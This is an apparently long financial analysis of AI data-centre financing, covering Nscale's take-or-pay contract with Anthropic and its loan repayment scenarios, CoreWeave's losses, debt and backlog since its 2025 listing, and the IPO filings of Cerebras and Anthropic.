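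Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* puts the cost of the campus's three buildings at $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. That averages about $24 billion per building, which is less than the $30 billion. The difference may be because the first building has to bear more than a third of shared costs such as the power plant, or because prices have risen since the estimate.

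Anthropic can end the agreements if the financing fails, if construction runs late, or if Nscale cannot keep the computing supply running to a strict standard. Lenders want a committed customer before they provide $30 billion, but Anthropic can leave if they don't provide it. Developers of power stations and pipelines face the same problem, and they usually solve it by completing the loan and the customer contract at nearly the same time. Nscale announced its contract first, so it is now trying to find lenders before its deadlines pass.

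In October the two companies were discussing a second agreement, for another 460 megawatts at the same site and about the same price. Nscale's total had risen by only $2.4 billion by 12 November, so it did not yet include a second deal. Signing one would raise the total to about $150 billion, nearly 60% of it from Anthropic, and roughly double the amount Nscale must borrow for Monarch.

### When the customer has to pay

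Nscale said in its prospectus that its take-or-pay contracts give it long-lasting cash flows and customers a fixed price. Under such a contract, Anthropic would still owe the full rent if its business slowed in 2030 and half its rented chips sat idle.

This protection begins only once Nscale delivers. Under at least one of the Anthropic agreements, the service term for a block of capacity starts after Nscale has installed it and Anthropic has accepted it. Even then, the amount Nscale can collect depends on keeping the service available.

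Each term begins on acceptance, so a delay postpones the rent without reducing it. If Monarch opened a year late and Anthropic stayed, the total contract value would still be $44.6 billion. But during the delay Nscale would owe $250 million a month in interest on a fully drawn $30 billion loan at 10%, and its chips would be a year older when they began to bring in rent.

Delays also let the customer decide whether to keep the contract. Suppose that by 2028 Anthropic could rent equivalent capacity elsewhere for 30% less. Leaving Nscale over a missed milestone would save it more than $13 billion over six years. If rents had risen instead, Anthropic would have good reason to accept the delay and keep the old price. Before delivery, Nscale's contracts are therefore least secure during a glut, when the company would need them most. A contract for a running data centre does not have this weakness,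 provided the service meets its standards and the customer can pay.

Anthropic would have other suppliers to turn to. It has announced computing agreements with Google, Broadcom, the chipmaker AMD and SpaceX, according to EconoTimes. It also said earlier in 2026 that growing use of its Claude models was straining its infrastructure, so it needs capacity now. It is uncertain how much it will need from 2028 onwards and whether it will be able to pay for it.

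### Whether the rent would repay the loan

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the interest rate. Suppose Nscale borrows the full $30 billion on the day rent begins and repays it in equal yearly instalments over the six years of the contract. Suppose also that the building, generators and chips are worth nothing at the end. The yearly instalment on a loan *L* at interest rate *r* over *n* years is:

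*L* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

At 7% interest the instalment is $6.3 billion a year, which leaves $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $7.4 billion rent for electricity, staff and everything else. At 10% the instalment is $6.9 billion, which leaves about $0.5 billion. At 16%, a rate typical of borrowers that lenders consider likely to default, it is $8.1 billion, about $0.7 billion more than the rent.

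Running costs are hard to estimate from outside. Drawing 460 megawatts all year uses about 4 million megawatt-hours, which would cost around $240 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. That is small compared with the rent, but it excludes maintenance, networking, spare parts and staff. Nscale's illustrative figures for the whole company imply that running costs take a quarter of revenue, if its adjusted profit leaves out interest and the cost of the chips, as such measures usually do. A quarter of Anthropic's rent is about $1.9 billion, which would leave $5.6 billion a year for the loan, less than the instalment at any of the three rates.

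The assumptions are severe, however, and relaxing them changes the answer.

| Assumption | Yearly instalment at 7% | At 10% | At 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion loan over six years, nothing left at the end | $6.3 billion | $6.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Shareholders provide $10 billion of the money | $4.2 billion | $4.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Site is worth $10 billion at the end, which repays the last part of the loan | $4.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
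| Repayment over ten years | $4.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Nscale borrows a year before rent begins | $6.7 billion | $7.6 billion | $9.4 billion |

Using shareholders' money makes the loan easier to repay, but shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do. Nscale would have to raise the $10 billion from investors who had just seen it postpone its IPO. The amount is more than three times what Nscale hoped to raise in the IPO.

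A remaining value of $10 billion is plausible. Chips make up about two-thirds of the estimated cost of the campus, so the building, generators and other equipment might account for $10 billion of the $30 billion. These can last for decades, though they will keep their value only if someone wants to rent a data centre there in 2034. Six-year-old chips may still bring in some revenue too.

Spreading the repayments over ten years lowers the instalments but increases the risk. At 10% interest, Nscale would still owe about $15.5 billion when Anthropic's contract ended. It would need a renewal or a new tenant to pay off the rest, and it would have to offer either six-year-old chips or spend more money on new ones.

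Borrowing before rent begins increases the instalments, and some of it is unavoidable because builders and chip suppliers want payment before the tenant starts paying. If the whole sum were outstanding for a year before rent began, the instalment at 10% would exceed the rent. Lenders pay out real loans in stages, so the true cost lies between the first and last rows. The amount needed is "at least" $30 billion, so the loan could be larger, and each extra $5 billion would add about $1.1 billion to the yearly instalment at 10%.

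Monarch can therefore be profitable if Nscale borrows cheaply, keeps running costs low, and either shares the cost with shareholders or retains a valuable site. At 16% the contract would lose money under most of these assumptions, even if Anthropic paid in full. Whether the project is worth building thus depends partly on lenders' confidence, and Nscale could lose the contract, or lose money on it, even if demand for computing does not fall.

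### Customers that withdrew

Several large companies have already left Nscale's projects or turned them down.

| Project | Who withdrew or declined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | OpenAI, April 2026 | Microsoft took over |
| Stargate UK, a joint project with OpenAI | OpenAI, April 2026 | Google planned to take OpenAI's place |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Microsoft, summer 2026; Google also declined | Anthropic agreed to rent the first building |
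| Loughton, England | Microsoft, October 2026 | Nscale said its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected |

Microsoft's departure from Monarch was the largest by capacity. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports that Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March and abandoned it in the summer. According to TechFeed's summary of earlier reporting, Microsoft left after reviewing its data centre portfolio, and Google declined after examining its capital spending plans. Anthropic then took capacity that both companies had passed on.

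The Loughton cancellation was smaller. At Nscale's average contract value per chip, the 23,040 GPUs in the site's first stage would represent $4 billion to $5 billion of the total. The total still rose between August and November, so Nscale either signed enough new business to outweigh the loss or had not counted Loughton in full. Because the published figure is net, new contracts can hide cancellations, and investors need to see the two separately.

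Nscale has also fallen behind in Norway. Its original plan called for 100,000 GPUs there by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's 2025 article *AI infrastucture provider Nscale secures $1.1bn in series B funding*. In September 2026 the company had 25,000 chips across all its sites, so to meet the target it would have had to install at least 75,000 more in Norway within about three months.

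Nscale's project in Portugal has gone better. When the company announced contracts with Microsoft for about 200,000 GPUs, it promised to begin delivering 12,600 of them in Portugal in the first quarter of 2026, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. Its capacity there began operating in the first half of that year.

Texas will be a harder test. Nscale planned to start delivering about 104,000 GPUs to Microsoft there in the third quarter, but in mid-September its five operating sites were all in Ireland, Norway and Portugal. Active contracts had jumped by November, so something large must have started up that autumn, possibly the Texas site.

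### Slow construction or weak demand

Slow construction is the better explanation for Loughton, where grid officials had said there would not be enough power until the 2030s. It also explains at least part of the shortfall in Norway, since Microsoft was willing to take over the project there. When Nscale filed its prospectus, it named long construction times and the difficulty of getting large amounts of reliable power as the industry's main constraints. But a developer that announces sites before securing their power, or sets dates it cannot meet, may lose customers to better-prepared rivals.

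Microsoft and Google's refusal of capacity at Monarch is harder to attribute to delay, because the planned opening was still more than a year away and the reported reasons concerned their own spending plans. Both are experienced buyers, and their decision suggests that hyperscalers' demand is limited at the price Nscale was asking. They may instead have preferred to build for themselves, doubted that a young company could deliver on such a scale, or already had enough capacity due in 2027 and 2028, though only the last of these would point towards a glut.

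Anthropic's deal shows that at least one customer valued the capacity highly. But Anthropic rented only 460 of the 1,350 megawatts that Microsoft had considered, which left about two-thirds of the first phase without a tenant. If the second agreement goes ahead, about 430 megawatts will remain unrented.

When OpenAI left Norway and Microsoft left Monarch, another company soon wanted the space, which would be unusual in a market with a serious surplus. But the replacements come from the same small group of companies. Microsoft replaced OpenAI in one project and left two others, while Google stepped in at one site and declined another. These companies compete with one another and base their plans on similar expectations about the growth of AI. If those expectations proved too high, most of them would probably cut back at about the same time, and Nscale would struggle to replace them at any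 site.

Microsoft also has an option, but no obligation, to take a further 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027. If it does so after seeing how Nscale performs on the first phase, that will show that it needs more computing power and trusts Nscale to deliver it. If Microsoft lets the option lapse after a late first phase, its reasons will be harder to interpret, because the delay could explain the decision. Slow construction would not be an adequate explanation if the first phase had opened on time.

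## CoreWeave's results since its 2025 listing

Nscale has opened too few sites to have much of a delivery record. CoreWeave, founded in 2017, has the longest public record of any neocloud building on a similar scale. It listed on Nasdaq in March 2025 and has published seven sets of quarterly results since. Its revenue has come close to or beaten its forecasts, but the company has made a net loss every quarter.

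### CoreWeave at its listing

CoreWeave initially grew as abruptly as Nscale. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Registration Filing summary*. By the end of 2024, CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres. It was using 360 megawatts of power and had contracted for 1.3 gigawatts in total.

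Quartr reports that committed contracts supplied 96% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue and lasted about four years on average. Fortune (2025), citing the prospectus, reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of revenue and an unnamed second customer for 15%.

Unlike Nscale, CoreWeave had an operating profit when it filed. CoreWeave (2026) reported 2024 operating income of $324 million, slightly less than its interest expense of $361 million. Its net loss was $863 million, mainly because of a $756 million revaluation charge, and a similar charge probably increases Nscale's losses too. CoreWeave owed $7.9 billion and had $15.1 billion of contracted revenue still to earn.

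CoreWeave's IPO raised far less than expected. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025) estimated its size on the day of the filing, but CoreWeave received $1.49 billion after the underwriting banks' fees. The company still expanded, borrowing $11.8 billion during 2025, about eight times what the IPO brought in. Private share sales raised another $3.0 billion in the first half of 2026, two-thirds of it from Nvidia.

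Those figures fit the view that a neocloud gains more from the borrowing a listing makes possible than from selling shares. But CoreWeave borrowed $7.0 billion in 2024, when it was still private, so lenders might have provided much of the money without a listing.

### Seven quarters of accounts

The table starts with the last quarter before the listing. Most of the figures come from CoreWeave's releases, including *Record First Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. The operating result for the third quarter of 2025 is the annual figure minus the results for the other three quarters.

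| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Net interest | Interest as share of revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $747 million | +$113 million | $149 million | 20% | $51 million |
| Q1 2025 | $982 million | –$27 million | $264 million | 27% | $315 million |
| Q2 2025 | $1,212 million | +$19 million | $267 million | 22% | $290 million |
| Q3 2025 | $1,365 million | +$51 million | $310 million | 23% | $110 million |
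| Q4 2025 | $1,572 million | –$89 million | $388 million | 25% | $452 million |
| Q1 2026 | $2,078 million | –$144 million | $536 million | 26% | $740 million |
| Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | –$49 million | $640 million | 25% | $626 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3,661 million | +$207 million | $846 million | 23% | $709 million |

Over the same period, spending, debt and contracted revenue grew as follows.

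| Period | Capital expenditure in the period | Debt at the end | Backlog at the end | Power in use / contracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8.7 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.1 billion | 0.36 / 1.3 gigawatts |
| 2025 | $10.3 billion | $21.4 billion | $66.8 billion | 0.85 / 3.1 gigawatts |
| Q1 2026 | $7.7 billion | $24.9 billion | $99.4 billion | 1.0 / 3.5 gigawatts |
| Q2 2026 | $6.4 billion | $35.1 billion | $104 billion | 1.5 / 3.7 gigawatts |
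| Q3 2026 | $7.5–9.6 billion (estimate) | $46.9 billion | $132.5 billion | 1.7 / 4.6 gigawatts |

Capital expenditure here means cash paid. The last figure is a range calculated from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which puts the gap between operating cash flow and capital expenditure at $7.5 billion. CoreWeave's forecasts seem to use a broader measure that probably counts equipment before the company has paid for it. For the second quarter of 2025, Converge Digest reports capital expenditure of $2.9 billion, while CoreWeave paid $2.45 billion in cash.

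CoreWeave's debt has grown almost sixfold since the end of 2024, while its quarterly revenue has grown almost fivefold. The debt figure excludes what the company owes on long-term data centre leases, which rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $16.3 billion in June 2026.

### Do losses shrink with scale?

As CoreWeave has grown, its net loss has increased in dollar terms, from $863 million in 2024 to $1,167 million in 2025 and $2,075 million in the first nine months of 2026, although defenders of neoclouds often argue that losses will shrink as the companies spread their fixed costs over more revenue.

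Subtracting interest from CoreWeave's operating result gives a loss of 2% of revenue in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 24% in the first nine months of 2026. This loss grew much faster than revenue in the year of the listing and has roughly kept pace with it since. The net loss fell from 45% of revenue in 2024 to 23% in 2025, but most of the 2024 net loss was the $756 million charge, which had nothing to do with running data centres. The first measure excludes such charges, along with tax.

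Share awards to staff rose from $31 million to $630 million in 2025 and caused more than half of that year's fall in operating margin. These awards use no cash, and by the first half of 2026 they had dropped from 12% of revenue to 7%. General and administrative costs fell from 13% of revenue to 7%. Growth reduced overheads as a share of revenue, but data centre costs rose by more. The cost of revenue, which covers direct costs such as rent and power, rose from 26% of revenue in 2024 to 34% in the first half of 2026, and depreciation rose from 45% to 55%.

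Opening sites quickly could produce this pattern, as it probably has at Nscale, but thinner profits on newer contracts would look much the same.

Whether CoreWeave's losses are growing relative to revenue also depends on the measure. In August 2026, Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* said the company was losing more for every dollar of sales. That was true of its adjusted net loss, which excludes share awards and rose from 11% of quarterly revenue to 22% in a year. The ordinary net loss was 24% of revenue in both quarters, because share awards fell relative to revenue, offsetting higher interest and data centre costs.

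CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026 was better than the headlines suggested, though it is only one quarter. The net loss rose more than sixfold from a year earlier, but a tax benefit of about $127 million had reduced the earlier loss. The operating loss including interest grew about 150%, from $259 million to $639 million, while revenue grew 168%. That loss was 17% of revenue, the smallest share since the listing. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, called the period a "breakout quarter" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

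Interest expense has not improved in the same way. It has equalled 22% to 27% of revenue in every quarter since the listing, because CoreWeave keeps borrowing for new sites as earlier ones start to bring in revenue. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* reports that the company expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave's annual forecast implies fourth-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion, so interest would again equal between a fifth and a quarter of revenue.

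To break even before tax, CoreWeave therefore needs an operating margin of about 23%, compared with 6% in the third quarter of 2026 and 17% in 2024. That target is demanding but not absurd. Interest also takes 23% of the rent from one of the invented neocloud's halls in its first year of operation, and the hall makes a small profit because its operating margin is 26%. CoreWeave's margin is lower partly because its accounts include unfinished halls as well as finished ones.

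CoreWeave's results in 2027 will be an early test of whether construction is keeping its operating margin low. The company expects to end 2026 with revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year, about 40% above the third-quarter rate, but with only about 9% more power in use. Much of the extra revenue must therefore come from newer chips that earn more per megawatt, or from sites that already have power but whose customers aren't yet paying in full. CoreWeave already pays rent on many of those sites, so its margin should rise noticeably once the revenue arrives, even after the added depreciation. If it doesn't, low rents from customers or high running costs become a more likely explanation than construction.

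### How much of the backlog arrived on time

CoreWeave has earned $13.4 billion in revenue since the start of 2025. That revenue and its September backlog total about $146 billion, which is roughly all the business it has had under contract over those 21 months. Only 9% of that total has become revenue. Most of the rest comes from contracts signed within the past year, so the low share doesn't mean that CoreWeave has had problems with customers or sites.

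CoreWeave's annual forecasts are a better test of whether it delivers on time. In August 2025 it expected revenue of $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion for the year. In November it lowered the range to $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion because an outside developer was behind schedule on a data centre (Fortune, 2025). Revenue for the year was $5.13 billion, about 2% below the midpoint of the August forecast.

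The delay had a far larger effect on spending. CoreWeave cut its 2025 capital expenditure forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Alpha Spread's summary of the company's call with analysts, *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), attributes the whole cut to that site and says most of the spending moved to the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's cash spending did nearly double that quarter.

The affected customer agreed to move back both the delivery date and the end of its contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. Computing power was scarce at the time, and CoreWeave told analysts in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the industry "remains capacity constrained." A customer with cheaper alternatives might have left instead of accepting the delay.

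Construction has since gone better. By June 2026 CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts in use, more than the 1.3 gigawatts it had under contract at the end of 2024. Some of the capacity in use may be at sites it added later, but it brought more than a gigawatt into use in only 18 months. In November 2026 it raised its revenue forecast for the year from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion. It also raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion, because it expected to deliver equipment to customers sooner than planned.

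Customers also seem to be paying their bills. Unpaid invoices reached $3.2 billion, or two quarters' revenue, at the end of 2025, which could have been a warning sign, but they fell to $2.5 billion, or one quarter's revenue, by June. Many of the December invoices were probably bills for future services, since the amount CoreWeave had received or billed for such services rose by $2.8 billion in the same quarter.

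### Dependence on single customers

CoreWeave has become much less dependent on any one customer. Its largest customer supplied 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article on the investment site Second Order. CoreWeave's filing does not name the customer. Nebius, another neocloud, got 33% of its revenue from its largest customer.

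The largest customer's share of revenue fell because revenue from other customers grew, not because CoreWeave lost a big account. Microsoft paid about $1.2 billion in all of 2024, and the largest customer now pays about $1.1 billion in a single quarter. Revenue from all other customers rose from about $730 million in 2024 to $2.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

The customer mix of CoreWeave's backlog changed faster than that of its revenue. One customer accounted for 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025, but by September no customer accounted for more than 35%. For a while, CoreWeave had only replaced its dependence on that customer with dependence on OpenAI, which signed an $11.9 billion contract in early 2025 and then added $4 billion. If CoreWeave had delivered little of this by June, OpenAI made up about half of the $30.1 billion backlog at that point.

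Meta has since added several agreements, including one for $21 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic has signed a multi-year agreement. CoreWeave also lists customers outside the AI industry, such as the machinery maker Caterpillar and the trading firm Jane Street. It does not say how much each pays, but contracts as large as Meta's suggest that a few AI companies still account for most of the backlog. CoreWeave could now survive losing one of them more easily than it could have survived losing Microsoft in 2024, but a general cut in AI spending would affect several at once.

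### Who pays for construction

In June 2026, $31.4 billion of CoreWeave's $35.1 billion of debt was recourse debt, meaning that lenders can pursue the whole company and not only the assets of a particular project. A neocloud that borrows separately for each site can, in principle, lose one site and keep the rest. CoreWeave has begun to borrow more in this way, including through an $8.5 billion loan facility in early 2026, part of which has a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

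Borrowing has since become harder. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some CoreWeave bonds recently yielded more than 16%. In November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at such yields the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt (debt with no claim on specific assets) through 2027. CoreWeave instead plans a loan tied to customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half that of its riskier bonds.

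The difference in interest rates matters for Nscale because its Anthropic data centre could be profitable at 7% but would lose money under most assumptions at 16%. CoreWeave's experience suggests that lenders may still accept the lower rate when a strong customer backs the loan. However, CoreWeave has already built and opened more than a gigawatt of capacity, which Nscale has not yet done.

Customers are becoming an important source of money for CoreWeave. In June 2026 it had $9.7 billion of deferred revenue, mostly payments for services it had yet to provide, up from $4.1 billion at the end of 2024. It expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results. Intrator told analysts that such payments and money from hardware partners like Nvidia would cover most of the company's capital needs in 2027.

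Global Data Center Hub found that customers' advance payments of $2.1 billion exceeded CoreWeave's entire operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Without them, the business would have used more cash than it produced, even before spending on chips and buildings. Large advance payments are better evidence of demand than signed contracts alone, because customers who have already paid have more to lose by leaving. But CoreWeave will not receive that money again when it delivers the service, and it will still have loans to repay then.

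### CoreWeave and Nscale compared

At its filing, Nscale was a much smaller business than CoreWeave had been at the same stage, with much larger contracts.

| | CoreWeave at filing, March 2025 | CoreWeave, September 2026 | Nscale, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $747 million | $3,661 million | $167 million (estimate) |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | $0.94 | $3.72 (nine months) |
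| Debt | $7.9 billion | $46.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Debt as a multiple of annualised revenue | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Contracted revenue | $15.1 billion | $132.5 billion | $103.4 billion (total contract value) |
| Contracted revenue as a multiple of annualised revenue | 5 | 9 | 155 |
| Share of contracted power in use | 28% | 37% | about 4% |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 62% (2024) | 30% | 52% (first half of 2026) |

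Nscale in 2026 looks more like CoreWeave in 2023 than CoreWeave when it listed in 2025. CoreWeave's revenue grew about 14-fold in 2023, to $229 million, and passed $1 billion the next year. Nscale's revenue grew about 14-fold in the first nine months of 2026, to $307.5 million. By this comparison, Nscale is trying to list more than a year earlier in its development than CoreWeave did.

Nscale's losses were much larger than CoreWeave's, though. CoreWeave's adjusted net loss for 2023, which includes interest but excludes revaluation charges and share awards, was $45 million. Nscale's operating loss, which excludes interest, was $837.5 million over nine months. Even if half of that were share awards and other costs that CoreWeave's measure excludes, Nscale would still have lost about nine times as much. Part of the reason is that Nscale is preparing for far more work than CoreWeave was in 2023,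 when CoreWeave's contracted revenue was $9.9 billion. But a company can grow rapidly at an early stage without losing as much as Nscale, as CoreWeave did.

Nscale has 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity, close to the 1.3 gigawatts that CoreWeave had contracted at the end of 2024. CoreWeave then brought online about 40 megawatts a month in 2025, and more than 60 a month over the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026. Nscale had roughly 55 megawatts running in September 2026. It would complete its contracted capacity in mid-2028 at the faster rate, or mid-2029 at the slower one. Either rate would be hard for Nscale to match, because CoreWeave started with much more capacity, experienced builders and 32 working sites.

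Nscale also counts on earning more per megawatt than CoreWeave does. Its illustrative $18.1 billion a year is about $13 million per megawatt. CoreWeave earned about $9 million per megawatt, annualized, in the third quarter of 2026, and its forecast for the end of the year implies about $11 million. Newer and more expensive chips could explain the difference, and the two companies may measure capacity differently. Still, CoreWeave has not yet shown that a large neocloud can earn as much per megawatt as Nscale expects from its contracts.

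### Why the contract multiples differ so much

CoreWeave's backlog is about nine times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and Nscale's total contract value is about 155 times its own. Backlog and total contract value are not quite the same measure. In its second-quarter release, CoreWeave (2026) defined backlog as remaining performance obligations plus other revenue it expects from committed contracts. Remaining performance obligations made up $103.7 billion of the June backlog of about $104 billion.

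Nscale's total is a looser measure that also includes revenue already earned and the maximum Anthropic might pay, so Nscale's remaining performance obligations would be a fairer comparison with CoreWeave's figure. Nscale's total and CoreWeave's figure both depend on the companies delivering the capacity.

The definitions cannot explain most of the gap, because the multiple would still be about 77 if Nscale had to remove half of its total to meet CoreWeave's standard. The multiple is high mainly because Nscale has hardly begun to collect revenue. It was about 370 based on Nscale's average quarterly revenue for the first half of 2026, and more than halved once a few sites had been open for a full quarter.

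The multiple therefore measures how much remains to be built and financed. If CoreWeave's contracts averaged between four and six years, they would bring in $22 billion to $33 billion a year, about one and a half to two times its present rate. Nscale has to grow 27-fold to reach the annual revenue in its illustrative figures.

### What one company's record can show

CoreWeave built more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in under two years, and large customers accepted and paid for it. This has answered one of the strongest doubts about neoclouds, that they would never build the data centres promised in contracts so much larger than the companies themselves. Nscale's plans are no longer unprecedented in scale, though it starts from a weaker position.

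CoreWeave's success is less useful for judging how often neoclouds succeed. Investors study the company because it grew large enough to list and kept raising money afterwards. A fair estimate of a newcomer's chances would have to include companies that failed to find chips, power or lenders, but they left no comparable accounts. CoreWeave also signed its early contracts when fewer rivals were offering capacity, and later won a large investment from Nvidia. A later entrant must compete for sites and customers with CoreWeave, which aims to have more than 8 gigawatts in use by 2030.

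Nscale's and CoreWeave's prospects are also linked because both rent computing capacity to Microsoft and Anthropic. Take-or-pay contracts give more protection to operating sites than to delayed ones, so a modest fall in these customers' demand could hurt Nscale badly but barely affect CoreWeave.

Bad results at CoreWeave would be more informative about later entrants than good results. If CoreWeave could not earn enough to cover its interest, despite its early start, running sites and billions of dollars in customer prepayments, most newcomers with similar debts and less experience would probably struggle too. Continued growth at CoreWeave would not show that the newcomers are safe.

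CoreWeave has not yet faced the contract renewals that would show whether demand lasts. It had almost no revenue before 2023, and its contracts averaged about four years when it listed, so the first large ones will probably not expire until 2027 or later. Much of its current revenue comes from sites that opened in 2025 and 2026, and customers at those sites may not have to decide whether to renew until the end of the decade.

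## The filings of Cerebras, Anthropic and OpenAI

CoreWeave and Nscale can collect their contracted revenue only if a handful of large customers keep paying. Two of those customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, prepared share listings in 2026, as did Cerebras, a chip designer whose biggest contract is with OpenAI. Of the three, only OpenAI has not published its accounts.

### Why a loss means something different in each business

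The money for AI computing starts with the people and businesses that use AI models. A software firm, for example, pays Anthropic when its programmers use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic pays data-centre companies for computing power, and those companies pay chip designers such as Nvidia. OpenAI earns and spends money in the same way. Cerebras designs unusually large chips, each made from a whole silicon wafer, and sells machines built around them. It also rents out computing power from data centres, so it competes with both Nvidia and the neoclouds.

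A neocloud's loss should shrink once it stops building, as long as rents don't fall. A chip designer has to pay engineers for years before it sells a chip, and that cost is about the same whether it sells a hundred machines or ten thousand, so its loss should shrink as sales grow, even if it keeps expanding. If the loss doesn't shrink, the company is selling too cheaply or has taken on expensive new projects.

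An AI lab buys computing both to run its current models for customers and to develop new ones. The first cost rises with sales, while the second is a bet on future sales. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in computing, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its computing of all kinds cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even if the full $2.4 billion fell in that quarter, more than half of the quarter's computing costs would have gone to developing models and other internal work.

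A lab could therefore turn a loss into a large profit if it stopped developing new models, but rivals would soon offer better ones and take its customers. Lenders also have less to claim if a lab that rents its computing fails, because it leaves mainly software and staff, while a failed neocloud leaves buildings and chips.

### Cerebras

In October 2025, Cerebras withdrew its first filing for a stock market listing amid regulatory scrutiny and concern about its reliance on one customer, according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip*. That customer was G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates that also owned a small stake in Cerebras. Cerebras filed publicly again on 17 April 2026 and listed in May.

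Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Registration filing*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, rose from 12% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Quartr gives Cerebras's net income for 2025 as $237.8 million, but the company's operations lost money. An article on techandbusinessorg.vercel.app puts the operating loss at $145.9 million and attributes the profit to a $363 million accounting gain on a forward contract, an agreement to carry out a transaction later on fixed terms. Cerebras had recorded a liability for the contract, and a fall in that liability counts as income. The site is little known, but its figures are consistent with Quartr's. The gain minus the operating loss is $217 million, and interest on Cerebras's cash could account for most of the remaining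 $21 million.

Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) puts net income for the same year at only $87.9 million. The difference is probably because companies with several classes of shares often report a second, lower profit figure for ordinary shareholders alone. As with Nscale, the operating loss is a better guide than net income. Cerebras kept about $199 million of its 2025 revenue after direct costs, a gross margin of 39%, and spent about $345 million on research, sales and administration.

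Cerebras still depends heavily on a few customers. According to the investment platform MicroVentures, G42 supplied 85% of revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, while Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence supplied 62% in 2025. Together they accounted for 86% of revenue in 2025, slightly more than G42 alone the year before, although MicroVentures says the concentration has "broadened somewhat". Both customers are in the Emirates, so a change in American export rules could affect them at once. Cerebras also reported material weaknesses in its financial controls for 2024 and 2025, meaning that its internal checks might have missed a serious error in the accounts.

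OpenAI is about to replace the Emirati customers as Cerebras's main source of revenue. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy $20 billion of computing from Cerebras, with a capacity of 750 megawatts. The deal made up about 81% of Cerebras's $24.6 billion backlog.

Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that Cerebras expected to earn about 15% of its backlog by the end of 2027, 43% in the following two years and the rest later. That 15% comes to $3.7 billion. Cerebras's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $180.1 million, according to Sacra. If every quarter of 2026 matched that one, Cerebras would have to earn about $3 billion in 2027 to reach that total, almost six times its 2025 revenue.

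The OpenAI contract also makes Cerebras more like a neocloud. Cloud computing and other services brought in $126 million, or 70%, of its second-quarter revenue, and Sacra says the company expects to use up about $3 billion of cash in 2026 and 2027 as it builds data-centre capacity. It had $1.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025. Cerebras has warned that turning its backlog into revenue depends on electricity, construction and its manufacturing partners, which have not promised it a fixed amount of production. It now has to pay for data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, as Nscale does for Anthropic, so its losses may not shrink as sales grow in the way a chip designer's should.

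### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft filing on 1 June 2026, published it on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the company's listing later that month as the largest IPO to date.

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. The table uses figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

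| 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4,731 million | – | –$1,667 million | –35% |
| Second quarter | $11,555 million | $6,824 million (144%) | +$974 million | +8% |
| Third quarter | $16,956 million | $5,401 million (47%) | –$567 million | –3% |

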